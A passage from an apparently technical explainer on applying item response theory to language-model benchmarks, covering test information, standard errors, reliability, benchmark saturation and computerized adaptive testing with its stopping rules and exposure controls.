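The floor helped on three benchmarks and made little difference on GSM8K, which consists of open-ended mathematics problems. The two-parameter model did better on WinoGrande, which is harder to explain because its questions have two options, so guessing should matter most there. The longer test isn't the whole reason, because under a looser stopping rule the two-parameter model needed only 51 questions and still had a smaller error, 3.6 points. The results for ability were also mixed. Under the strictest rule, the two-parameter estimates were closer to the full-benchmark ability on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, but they took more questions. Li and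 colleagues conclude that the three-parameter model is optional.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, go further and add a fourth parameter, d, for questions that even the strongest models sometimes fail. The success curve then levels off at d instead of 1, and the information is

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

Setting d to 1 gives back the three-parameter formula. They used neural networks to fit this model to the answers of only 12 language models on 41,871 questions, and report that it worked best with all four parameters. As evidence of stability, they refitted it on random subsets of the questions, and the new discriminations correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.82. But every refit used answers from the same 12 language models, so the check can't show whether 12 others would produce similar values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that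 by splitting the models instead of the questions.

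## Adding up information and comparing sets of questions

Even a Rasch question whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability gives only 0.25 units of information, so a useful ability estimate takes many questions. A tester can calculate the total information from a set of questions by adding up the information from each one.

### Why information adds up

Fisher information is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood, to which each answer adds one term. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The information in the whole set, or test information, is therefore

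I_test(θ) = I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + Iₙ(θ)

Every term in the sum is a question's information at the same ability. For a model of ability 0, questions of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 give about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20 units of information. The total is about 0.64 when the values are added before rounding.

A question thus contributes the same amount of information whatever else is in the set. Some older measures of question quality lack this property. For instance, the correlation between success on a question and the total score changes when a tester replaces the other questions. With Fisher information, a tester who removes a question can update the total by subtracting that question's term. A tester can also build a short fixed test from the questions with the largest terms, as Dhar and colleagues did when they kept half of each benchmark.

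Adding up information relies on local independence. Suppose a set of 40 questions consists of 20 different questions and an exact copy of each. All are perfectly matched to a model's ability, and the model answers each copy as it answered the original. The formula gives 10 units of information, but the true figure is 5 because the copies add nothing.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou met a milder version of this issue in ProofGrid. In one of its proof-writing tasks, the problems come in families with a shared hidden structure, and a model that can apply the right trick to one problem tends to solve others in the same family. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore calibrated the families separately, so that mastery of a family's trick counts as ability on that family's scale.

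### From information to standard error

Test information determines how far an ability estimate is likely to be from the truth. Near the peak of the log-likelihood, its slope falls along an almost straight line, losing I_test for each extra logit of ability. At the true ability, the slope is some chance amount S, with mean 0 and variance I_test. At the estimated ability, the slope is zero. The estimate therefore misses the true ability by about S / I_test, which has a variance of I_test / I_test², or 1 / I_test. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is the square root of that variance:

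standard error ≈ 1 / √I_test

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and has a 50% chance of getting each one right. On average it will get 50 right, and the actual number typically differs from that by about 5. The test information is 25, so each extra right answer raises the ability estimate by about 1/25 of a logit, and five extra raise it by about 0.2. This matches the formula, 1/√25.

In a long test, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true ability. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased estimation method can have a standard error below 1/√I_test, so a cleverer scoring formula can't make up for uninformative questions.

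The approximation is poor when a test is short or badly matched to the model's ability. In the earlier example with three questions, the information at the estimated ability of 0.80 is 0.58, so the standard error is 1.3 logits and the answers barely narrow down the model's ability. For thirty questions that are all three logits too easy, the formula gives a standard error of 0.86, but the model will answer all thirty correctly 23% of the time, and maximum likelihood then gives no finite estimate.

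### The smallest number of questions that will do

No Rasch question gives more than 1/4 of a unit, so n questions give at most n/4. A standard error of s requires 1/s² units. Together these give a floor:

n ≥ 4 / s²

Halving the standard error therefore takes at least four times as many questions. The table shows the minimum number of questions and how much it rises when the questions are less than ideal. The last column assumes four-option questions with a guessing floor of 25%, a discrimination of 1 and the best possible difficulty.

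| Standard error | Model passes 50% | Model passes 73% | Model passes 95% | Four options, best difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 21 | 89 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 57 | 246 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 128 | 554 | 162 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 509 | 2,214 | 647 |

An error of 0.3 logits is the difference between a 50% and a 57% chance of answering the same question correctly. Telling two models apart is harder than estimating one model's ability, because both estimates contain errors. If each estimate has a standard error of s, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.41s. For a gap of half a logit to exceed the usual 95% margin, each model has to answer at least 123 questions perfectly matched to its ability.

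An adaptive test can get closer to this floor than a fixed test does, but it can't go below it, and a small question bank soon runs out of well-matched questions. For questions with discrimination a, the floor is 4/(a²s²), so raising the discrimination from 1 to 2 cuts the number of questions needed for a standard error of 0.1 from 400 to 100.

A prior also makes an ability estimate seem more precise. In the procedure that Arkoudas and Batzoglou use to score models, the standard normal prior adds 1 to the curvature of the function they maximise. Four perfectly matched questions with a discrimination of 1 would add the same amount, so twelve such questions appear to give the precision of sixteen, even though the extra precision comes from the prior rather than the answers.

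### Reliability

Studies of testing often report reliability instead of a standard error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ability estimates that comes from real differences between models, with the rest coming from error. If the true abilities have a standard deviation of σ, then

reliability = σ² / (σ² + average squared standard error)

Researchers estimate a test's reliability by dividing the average squared standard error by the variance of the maximum-likelihood ability estimates, then subtracting the result from 1. A value of 1 would mean error-free measurement.

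When σ is 1 and every model gets the same test information I, reliability is I / (I + 1). A reliability of 0.80 then takes 4 units of information, 0.90 takes 9 and 0.95 takes 19. A Rasch question gives at most a quarter of a unit, so these reliabilities require at least 16, 36 and 76 questions. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles the minimum length of the test.

Unlike the standard error, reliability depends on how much the tested models vary in ability. The 36 questions that give a reliability of 0.90 among models with a standard deviation of 1 logit give only 0.69 among models with a standard deviation of half a logit, although they measure each model's ability just as precisely. High reliability across old and new models together therefore doesn't show that a benchmark can rank the newest ones, which may be close in ability.

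### Three sets of thirty questions

Test information has a value at every ability, so comparing two sets of questions means comparing two curves. Under the Rasch model, a question's information equals the slope of its success curve, so the area under its information curve is the total rise in P, from 0 to 1. Every Rasch question therefore has an area of exactly 1, whatever its difficulty, and thirty questions have a total area of 30. A test designer choosing thirty questions can change where on the ability scale the information is concentrated, but not the total.

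The table gives the test information for three sets of thirty questions at four ability levels, with the standard error in brackets. Set A's questions all have difficulty 0. Set B has one question every 0.2 logits, from −2.9 to 2.9. Set C's questions all have difficulty 2.

| | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A (all at 0) | 3.15 (0.56) | 7.50 (0.37) | 3.15 (0.56) | 1.36 (0.86) |
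| Set B (spread out) | 3.62 (0.53) | 4.53 (0.47) | 3.62 (0.53) | 2.49 (0.63) |
| Set C (all at 2) | 0.53 (1.37) | 3.15 (0.56) | 7.50 (0.37) | 5.90 (0.41) |

Set A gives the most information about models with ability near 0. Set C gives the most about strong models but almost none about weak ones. Set B is not the most informative set at its own centre, but its standard error stays between 0.47 and 0.63 for abilities from −3 to 3.

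The best set depends on the models' abilities. If these are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reliabilities of A, B and C are 0.85, 0.81 and 0.68. If a new generation of models raises the mean to 2, the reliabilities become 0.68, 0.75 and 0.85. A tester who can't predict how able the models will be loses little by spreading the questions over a range of difficulties. Matching thirty Rasch questions to each model individually would give a reliability of 0.88 for either group, the most that adaptive testing could achieve with that many Rasch questions.

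If a tester only wants to know whether a model's ability is above some threshold, the spread of abilities among the models hardly matters. The best set contains only questions with difficulties close to the threshold, because only the precision there affects the decision.

The area under the curve between two abilities equals the difference in the number of questions that two models with those abilities should get right. A model of ability 2 should get 11.4 more questions right than a model of ability 0 on Set A or Set C, but only 8.5 more on Set B, because Set B is spread out and much of the area under its curve lies outside that interval.

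Sharper questions give more total information, since the area under a two-parameter information curve is a. Guessing reduces this total. For a four-option question with a floor of 25%, integrating the three-parameter formula gives an area of 0.54a, a loss of almost half.

On real benchmarks, the tails of these curves can be very thin. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated each question's information at five abilities, from that of the weakest model in its data to that of the strongest. A large fraction of the questions had less than 0.0001 units, and this was most common at the two ends of the range. A Rasch question gives that little information only when its difficulty is more than nine logits from the model's ability, while a question with a discrimination of 3 does so at 3.8 logits.

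In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues examined the same effect on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. They simulated a language model's training as fifty steps, with ability rising evenly from −7 to 7, and calculated each question's information at every step. The most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, so a fixed set that worked well for the early steps would have been of little use later.

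### Relative efficiency and the need for a shared scale

The relative efficiency of two sets is the ratio of their test information at a given ability. Set A's efficiency relative to Set B is 1.66 at an ability of 0, 0.87 at 2 and 0.54 at 3. The ratio equals 1 at about 1.7 logits on either side of zero, so Set A is more informative between those points and Set B is more informative outside them.

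The ratio shows how many times longer the less informative set would have to be to match the other. A tester would need about 50 questions spread out like those in Set B, 1.66 times as many as Set B has, to match Set A at an ability of 0. Matching Set C at an ability of 2 would take about 71 questions of difficulty 0.

Unlike the information values, relative efficiency doesn't depend on the unit of ability. Even stretching the scale unevenly doesn't affect it. This changes the shape of both information curves, but at any one ability it multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

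But the two curves must share a scale. In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou set the average ability of their 24 models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 separately for each task, so the tasks don't share a scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an ability of 2.14 in proof masking, where a model restores the hidden parts of a proof, 1.49 in one of the proof-checking tasks and 3.27 in a task of writing proofs in an austere formal style. If we laid the three information curves over one another, the same point on the axis would correspond to different models on different curves, and a ratio of the curves' heights would be meaningless.

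One solution is to calibrate both sets together, on models that have answered all the questions. This assumes that both sets measure the same ability, which may be false. Hofmann and colleagues tried a single scale for six benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate scale for each. Where a joint scale fits badly, neither of two benchmarks can be called more informative in general, because they give information about different things.

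### One number for a range of abilities

A curve is awkward to report, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou reduce it to a single number in several steps. They start with test information, leaving out questions that every model solved or every model failed. They then choose a band of abilities, from θ₁ to θ₂, and average the curve over it. For one two-parameter question, the average is

a × (P(θ₂) − P(θ₁)) / (θ₂ − θ₁)

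which for a Rasch question is the rise in the chance of success across the band, divided by the band's width. Adding these averages over all the questions gives the average for the set.

Long sets have an advantage on this measure. Dividing by the number of questions makes sets of different lengths comparable, but a value of 0.15 per question still has no obvious meaning by itself.

The last step compares the set with an ideal one. To define the ideal set, Arkoudas and Batzoglou keep each question's discrimination but move its difficulty to the midpoint of the band, where it would give the most information on average. The normalised score, which lies between 0 and 1, is the actual set's average information divided by the ideal set's. The results for the three sets of thirty questions, on a band from −1 to 1, are as follows.

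| | Average information | Per question | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A (all at 0) | 6.93 | 0.231 | 1.00 |
| Set B (spread out) | 4.46 | 0.149 | 0.64 |
| Set C (all at 2) | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.48 |

For proof masking, Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a normalised score of 0.63 on the band from −2 to 0.2, which contains the weakest 14 of their 24 models. On average across that band, the questions give 63% of the information they would give if they all had a difficulty of −0.9. Few of ProofGrid's tasks separate weak models well, and proof masking is one of the better ones. A normalised score means little without its band. For example, a proof-checking task scored 0.93 on the band from −0.7 to 0.7 but only 0.21 on the band from −1.9 to −0.6.

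Arkoudas and Batzoglou also warn that a set can easily score high on a very wide band. On a band from −3 to 3, Set C scores 0.80, although all its questions have a difficulty of 2 and it gives almost no information about the lowest third of the band. Set A scores a perfect 1.00 there and Set B 0.85, yet B is nearly twice as informative as A at both ends of the band. Averaging hides a set's weak spots, so the lowest point of the curve is a better guide for somebody who needs acceptable precision throughout a band.

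A more serious weakness is that the ideal set has the same discriminations as the real one, so thirty low-discrimination questions at the midpoint of the band score 1.00, as do thirty high-discrimination ones. When the difficulties are poorly matched to the band, the low-discrimination questions even score higher. The next table varies only the discrimination of thirty questions of difficulty 2, again on the band from −1 to 1.

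| Discrimination | Average information | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 0.15 |

The set with the most information has the lowest score. A sharp question concentrates its information in a narrow range, so its ideal is much higher and it loses more when its difficulty doesn't suit the band. The score measures how well the difficulties suit the band, although Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduce it as a measure of how strongly a task discriminates between models within the band. A reader who wants to know how much the task reveals also needs the average information per question.

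Another reason for caution is that the calibration used only 24 models, so some bands contain very few. ProofGrid includes a family of proof-writing problems based on Tseitin formulas, which encode contradictory parity constraints on a graph. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a normalised score of 0.845 for this family on the band from 0.9 to 3.1, and conclude that the family is very good at separating top models. But most of its problems have difficulties above 2, and the only model above about 1.6 was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly 3.0. The upper part of the family's information curve therefore depends largely on which problems that one model happened to solve.

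### What a score near 100% implies

Information curves require calibrated questions, but under the Rasch model a benchmark score alone is enough to set an upper limit. Let p be a model's average chance of success over the questions, so that p is also its expected score. The average information per question is the average of P − P², and since the average of the squares equals p² plus the variance of P,

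average information = p(1 − p) − variance of P across questions

A variance can't be negative, so the average information per question is at most p(1 − p). It reaches that limit only if all the questions are equally hard. At a score of 90% the limit is 0.09, and at 99% it is 0.0099.

The test information is always smaller than the number of questions we expect the model to get wrong, because P(1 − P) is smaller than 1 − P. It is also smaller than the number we expect it to get right. To reach a standard error of 0.3, a benchmark therefore has to be hard enough that we expect the model to fail more than 11 questions, however many it contains.

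FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, shows how severe this can be. The journalist henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figure as 98%. The benchmark's documentation, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, lists 43 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 private ones, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers out of 41.

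The table applies the limit to this score and to two earlier ones that henry gives, assuming 41 problems in each case.

| Model | Score | Most information per question | Most test information | Smallest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0.141 | 5.79 | 0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 0.088 | 3.62 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 0.023 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

If the difficulty of all 41 problems exactly matched a model's ability, they would give 10.25 units of information and a standard error of 0.31 logits. For GPT-6 Astra, they give less than a tenth of that information. If all the problems were equally hard, GPT-6 Astra's ability would be about 1.5 logits above Claude Fable 5's, but the standard error of that gap would be about 1.1 logits. The benchmark provides only weak evidence about which model is stronger at this kind of mathematics, even though their scores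 are seven points apart.

These limits use the observed score in place of the expected score, which matters when a model has made only one mistake. A model with an expected score of 93% would miss at most one of 41 problems about a fifth of the time, and the limit based on that expected score would be 2.7 units. The limits also assume a discrimination of 1. If every problem had a discrimination of 2, the limits would be four times as high and the standard errors half as large.

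Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated on different grounds, as henry explains. Every problem had been solved at least once by some model, the last of them by GPT-6 Astra. Because that criterion pools successes across many models and many attempts, a benchmark could meet it and still be informative if each of those models could solve only half of the problems.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish ceiling saturation, where the strongest two or three models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. A benchmark with only ceiling saturation has an information curve that is low at the top of the ability range but may be high elsewhere, so it can still be used to compare weaker models. With discriminative saturation, the curve is low at the abilities of most models that anyone wants to test.

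A longer test can partly compensate for easy questions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote a score of 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At that score, each question gives at most 0.082 units of information on average, but 500 questions can give 41 units, as much as 164 perfectly matched questions. The standard error could then be as low as 0.16 logits. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5%, which would put it only 0.06 logits higher if all the questions were equally hard, so the test still couldn't separate the two models.

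Zhou and colleagues examine saturation one question at a time. Alongside Fisher information, they calculate each question's local efficiency headroom, which is the slope of its success curve at the ability of the strongest model observed. For a Rasch question, this equals the question's information for that model. They take a high value as a sign that even the best model is far from the flat top of the curve. A low value is harder to interpret because the curve is also flat at the bottom, where even the best model nearly always fails.

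Tier 4 has been close to both ends. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, as henry recalls, which limits the information to 0.048 per question. Later, when the leading models were passing about half of the problems, the limit reached its maximum of 0.25. The newer FrontierMath Erdős, which asks for formally verified proofs of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, is now at the hard end. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of its 68 problems. Under the Rasch model, these problems can give at most 1.9 units of information about GPT-6 Astra's ability, so the standard error is at least 0.72.

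## Choosing the next question

Any fixed set of questions suits some abilities better than others, but an adaptive test soon gives a strong AI model hard questions and a weak one easy questions. In *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test. The GRE and GMAT, admission exams for graduate and business schools, are modern examples.

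### The test as an algorithm

An adaptive test needs a calibrated question bank and repeats a short cycle:

1. Set the ability estimate to a default value, usually 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused question at the current estimate, and ask the question with the most.
3. Record whether the answer is right or wrong.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the test has reached its question budget or its target standard error. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

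Step 2 is the maximum-information rule. Ideally, the tester would pick the questions that bring the final estimate closest to the true ability. Zhuang and colleagues point out that nobody can solve this problem directly, because the true ability is unknown. Under the rule, the tester uses the current estimate in place of the true ability and considers only the next question, not the ones after it.

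Under the Rasch model, a question gives less information the further its difficulty is from the model's ability, so the most informative choice is the unused question whose difficulty is nearest the ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, a question further from the estimate can be more informative if it discriminates more strongly between ability levels. If the questions can also be answered correctly by guessing, the best difficulty is somewhat below the estimate.

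Testers choose the first question in different ways. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which tests successive versions of a working AI agent, starts every run with an ability estimate of 0. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, draw the first question at random from a bank of medical exam questions. A tester who already has a rough estimate of the model's ability can start from that instead.

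### Three questions by hand

Suppose a bank has several Rasch questions with difficulties at every half logit (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.0 and so on). The tester uses a standard normal prior and estimates ability as the peak of the posterior, which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood.

The estimate starts at 0, so the first question has difficulty 0. The AI model gets it right. The new estimate is the peak of the posterior, where the slope of the log-likelihood, 1 − P, equals the downward slope of the log-prior, θ. This gives 0.40. The nearest available difficulty is 0.5, and the model gets that question right too. Now the two values of 1 − P must add up to θ, which gives an estimate of 0.76.

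The rule picks difficulty 1.0 for the next question because it is 0.24 logits from the estimate, while difficulty 0.5 is 0.26 logits away. The model gets the question wrong and the estimate falls to 0.50, so the fourth question will have difficulty 0.5.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Test information | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
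| 1 | 0 | right | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.0 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The last column is approximately 1/√(I_test + 1), where the 1 comes from the prior. Three Rasch questions can give at most 0.75 units of information, and these three come close because their difficulties almost match the ability estimate. Even so, the posterior is only about a quarter narrower than the prior.

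The ability estimate moves in smaller steps as the test goes on. Each answer moves it by roughly (u − P) / (I_test + 1), where I_test includes the new question. For well-matched questions, the nth answer moves the estimate up or down by about 2/(n + 4), which is 0.40 for the first answer, 0.25 for the fourth and 0.02 for the hundredth. This resembles stochastic approximation, a method for finding an unknown value with shrinking steps. Chang and Ying recount that Lord arrived at adaptive testing in 1971 by applying that method to exams.

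Because the estimate moves in small steps, a poor starting estimate makes the early questions less informative. Suppose a model of ability 3 takes this test and gets the first seven questions right. The rule selects questions of difficulty 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the estimate is then only 2.04. At the model's true ability, these questions give 0.82 units of information, compared with 1.75 for seven questions matched to that ability. Early in a test, the rule maximises information at an estimate that may be far from the true ability, which is one reason to use selection criteria other than Fisher information.

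The share of right answers means little in such a test, because the rule steers every model towards questions it passes about half the time. A stronger model might also get two of its first three questions right, but on harder questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* warns that the pass rate on the selected questions may not be close to the pass rate on the whole benchmark. A tester who wants a benchmark score can use score reconstruction, which counts each unasked question as the model's predicted probability of answering it correctly. Suppose a model answers 27 of 50 questions correctly from a bank of 1,000, and its predicted probabilities on the other 950 add up to 693. The reconstructed score is (27 + 693) / 1,000, or 72%.

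### When to stop

An adaptive test can stop after a fixed number of questions, which makes its cost predictable but lets the precision vary from model to model. To get the same precision for every model, the test can instead run until the standard error reaches a target, however many questions that takes. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) does this, ending the test once the standard error, 1/√I_test, falls below a threshold.

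The standard normal prior adds as much information as four Rasch questions whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. Reaching a target standard error of 0.3 takes at least 45 Rasch questions if the standard error is calculated without the prior, and at least 41 if the prior is included.

Li and colleagues combine a target with a minimum of 30 questions, to guard against stopping early after lucky guesses, and a maximum of 500. On TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, tests averaged 30 questions whether the target was 0.2 or 0.3, so the minimum, rather than the target, must have determined the length of nearly all of them.

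A test that runs until it reaches a precision target can be long if the bank lacks suitable questions. Zheng and colleagues used 2,815 questions calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students, with difficulties from −1.11 to 1.44. Some of the language models they tested finished after 23 questions. OpenAI's o1, with an estimated ability of 2.42, needed 73 and answered 90% of them correctly. The bank had no questions hard enough for o1, so each answer gave less information.

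Somebody who only wants to know whether a model's ability exceeds a threshold can stop once the estimate is clearly on one side. If the estimate is one logit from the threshold, a standard error of 0.5 puts it two standard errors away, which takes as few as 16 Rasch questions. At a distance of 0.2 logits, the same margin takes at least 400. (Checking after every answer gives chance more opportunities to cross the line, so the margin should be wider than in a test of fixed length.)

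### How much matching can save

The natural comparison is with a test that draws questions at random from the same bank and runs until it reaches the same standard error s. If a random question gives Ī units of information on average, the random test needs about 1/(s²Ī) questions. Under the Rasch model, even perfect matching needs 4/s². The fraction saved is therefore at most

1 − 4Ī

To calculate Ī, suppose a large bank has difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3. The area under a question's information curve equals the rise in P, so Ī is the model's chance of answering the easiest question correctly minus its chance for the hardest, divided by 6. For a model of ability 0, that is (0.953 − 0.047) / 6, or 0.151.

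| Ability | Average information, random question | Most that matching can save | Random questions for a standard error of 0.3 | Matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.151 | 40% | 74 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 42% | 78 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 52% | 93 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 67% | 134 | 45 |

These are upper limits. A real test spends its first questions finding the right region and may later run out of well-matched ones.

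The model's expected score p on the bank shows where the savings come from. Average information is p(1 − p) minus the variance of P across questions, so the limit can also be written as

(2p − 1)² + 4 × variance of P

The first term is large when the bank as a whole is too easy or too hard for the model, and the second is large when the questions' difficulties are widely spread. At ability 0, the whole 40% comes from the spread. At ability 3, the expected score is 88%, and 59 of the 67 percentage points come from the bank being too easy.

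A saving of 90% would require random questions to give only 0.025 units on average. That would happen if nearly all of them were about 3.6 logits from the model's ability, so that it had either a 97% or a 3% chance of passing each one. Random choice works poorly with such questions, and an adaptive test can easily beat it by a wide margin as long as the bank contains a few questions at the right level. In simulations with the Rasch model, Truong and colleagues report savings of up to 86% over random choice. By the same reasoning, their random questions must have given roughly 0.035 units on average, about a seventh of the peak.

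Unequal discriminations can also raise the saving, because information grows with a². Suppose all the questions have the right difficulty, but one in ten has a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 1. A random question gives 0.325 units of information on average. The maximum-information rule picks the questions with a discrimination of 2 first. These give 1 unit each, so the test needs 67% fewer questions until they run out. Little of this gain depends on adapting the test to the model, because a tester could put the same questions into a fixed test.

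Zheng and colleagues' simulation suggests how much even small differences in discrimination can matter. The discriminations in their question bank had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of only 0.08. For simulated test-takers with abilities spread from −3.5 to 3.5, the rule took an average of 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316, 35% fewer than the 89 needed with random choice. Reaching that standard error takes 36 perfectly matched questions with a discrimination of 1, but some of the real language models reached it in 23. The rule had nearly 3,000 questions to choose from, enough to find a couple of dozen with discriminations of about 1.25 or more.

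Claims of much larger savings usually compare the adaptive test with the whole question bank. Zheng and colleagues, for example, report that their adaptive test cut the number of questions by 98.7%, from 2,815 to an average of 37. The whole bank measures ability far more precisely than the target requires, so most of this reduction comes from accepting a larger error. A short test of randomly chosen questions would achieve much of it too.

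The advantage over random choice also shrinks as the test gets longer, since both methods end up selecting many of the same questions. Hofmann and colleagues found that their adaptive method's ranking error was 9.9 ranks lower than that of random choice with 10 questions, and 0.8 ranks lower with 500.

### Whether the estimate settles on the true ability

The formula for the standard error assumes the questions were chosen in advance. In an adaptive test, an early wrong answer changes which questions come later, so the terms in the slope of the log-likelihood are no longer independent. It isn't obvious that their variances still add up, or that the ability estimate recovers from misleading early answers.

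The key fact is that the rule chooses a question before seeing the answer to it. Whatever happened earlier, the next term u − P still averages zero at the true ability. The product of any two different terms therefore also averages zero, which is enough for the variances to add. (Probability theorists call a running total of such terms a martingale.)

Chang and Ying use this fact to analyse an idealised Rasch test with a question available at every difficulty and no prior. If the model gets the first question right, each new question is at least as hard as the last until the model gets one wrong. If it gets the first question wrong, each new question is no harder than the last until it gets one right. From then on, the maximum likelihood estimate of ability is finite, and the test sets the next question's difficulty equal to it.

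They prove that the estimate converges to the true ability with probability 1 as the number of questions n grows. In a long test, its error is approximately normal with variance 4/n. A tester who knew the ability in advance and asked only perfectly matched questions would get the same variance, so searching for the right level does not increase the variance in the long run. If the question bank offers only certain difficulties, the estimate still converges, but its variance is one over the information from the chosen questions.

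The two-parameter model needs an upper limit on discrimination, a. When a question's difficulty matches the ability, its information is a²/4, so without a limit the best question would have infinite discrimination. Chang and Ying prove convergence when all discriminations lie between two fixed positive limits and each difficulty equals the current ability estimate.

They also show that a test can fail without those limits. Suppose the kth question has a discrimination of k³, the estimate starts well below the true ability, and the first answers are wrong. The later questions discriminate so sharply, and are so far below the true ability, that the model almost always gets them right. But each right answer moves the estimate by less than the last, and the estimate has a positive probability of stalling more than one logit too low, even if every later answer is right. Discriminations that shrink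 too quickly cause a different failure. If the kth question has a discrimination of 1/k, the total information never exceeds 0.42 units, however long the test is.

When the model allows for guessing, the likelihood equation can have several solutions. Chang and Ying replace it with an approximation that has at most one solution, and prove convergence for that version.

These results describe tests that grow without limit, with correct question parameters and an inexhaustible bank. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Lee and Li, 2026) covers tests of one or more abilities that ask each question at most once. It also proves that the estimate converges and that its error is approximately normal, but for these tests it assumes that the average information per question stays above some positive level and settles to a limit. A bank that runs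 out of suitable questions could violate that assumption. Lee and Li add that the normality result can be extended to tests that stop at a target precision. In their simulations with two abilities, every information-based rule gave smaller errors than random choice after 30 questions, which is some evidence that these rules help in tests of practical length.

### Limiting exposure and balancing content

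If every test starts from the same ability estimate and always takes the most informative question, every model gets the same first question, and similar models get nearly the same test. A few questions are then used much more often than the rest. In human exams, candidates may pass these questions on to others. For language models, Zhuang and colleagues point to contamination, where benchmark questions end up in the training data and inflate later scores.

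A simple remedy is to choose at random among the few most informative questions, as Li and colleagues do with the top five. Under the Rasch model this loses little information, because a question whose difficulty is close to the estimated ability is almost as informative as one that matches it exactly. The loss can be greater if one question discriminates between ability levels much better than the next four.

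Li and colleagues' results show that the top-five rule still draws mostly on a small part of the bank. On HellaSwag, with the strictest target, two models' tests shared 11% of their questions on average. They regard this as low, since fixed tests overlap completely, but if each test were about 41 questions drawn at random from the 5,600, the overlap would be only 0.7%.

The Sympson–Hetter method controls exposure more directly. After the rule picks a question, a random draw determines whether it is used, and the questions picked most often have the lowest chance of being used. If the question is rejected, the method tries the next most informative one. Zhuang and colleagues note that this limits the use of overused questions but doesn't necessarily bring neglected ones into use.

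Another method, a-stratification, sorts the question bank by discrimination and saves the most discriminating questions for late in the test. Chang and Ying recommend it for precision as well as for limiting exposure, because a highly discriminating question is informative over only a narrow range of abilities and so is a poor choice while the ability estimate is still rough. In a simulation, they found smaller errors when discrimination rose during the test than when it fell.

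The maximum-information rule also ignores what a question is about. On a benchmark covering algebra and geometry, it could select almost only algebra questions if those happened to distinguish better between stronger and weaker models. Designers of human exams therefore add constraints. Chang and Ying mention fixed proportions for each content area, correct answers spread evenly over options A to D, and a cap on questions with negative wording. The test then picks the most informative question that the constraints allow. Li and colleagues argue that shortened benchmarks need such balancing too, although their published algorithm has no content constraint.

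Requiring a mix of topics lowers the information per question, so a test needs more questions to reach the same standard error. If the questions in the required areas give 0.20 units instead of 0.25, the test has to be 25% longer. The extra length is worthwhile when the benchmark is meant to cover several skills. If a single ability explained all the answers, the mix of topics wouldn't affect what the test measures.

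### The cost of asking one question at a time

An adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next question. This adds little delay for a person, who answers one question at a time anyway, but a language model could otherwise answer many at once. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, lists this delay among the drawbacks of adaptive selection.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the adaptive test took an average of 8.4 minutes per model, and the full bank took 6.9 hours. If those times are for questions asked one after another, a tester who could send 50 questions at once would also finish the full bank in about 8 minutes. The adaptive test would still be far cheaper, because it used about 30,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) instead of 1.77 million. Choosing the questions took between 9 and 76 seconds of computing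 time per model in Li and colleagues' tests.

One compromise is to ask questions in batches and update the estimate after each batch. Late in a test, this loses very little information. After 40 well-matched Rasch questions, one more answer moves the estimate by about 0.045 logits, so ten more typically move it by about 0.14. A question 0.14 logits from the estimate still gives more than 99% of the peak information. Batches lose more at the start, when a few answers can move the estimate by a whole logit.

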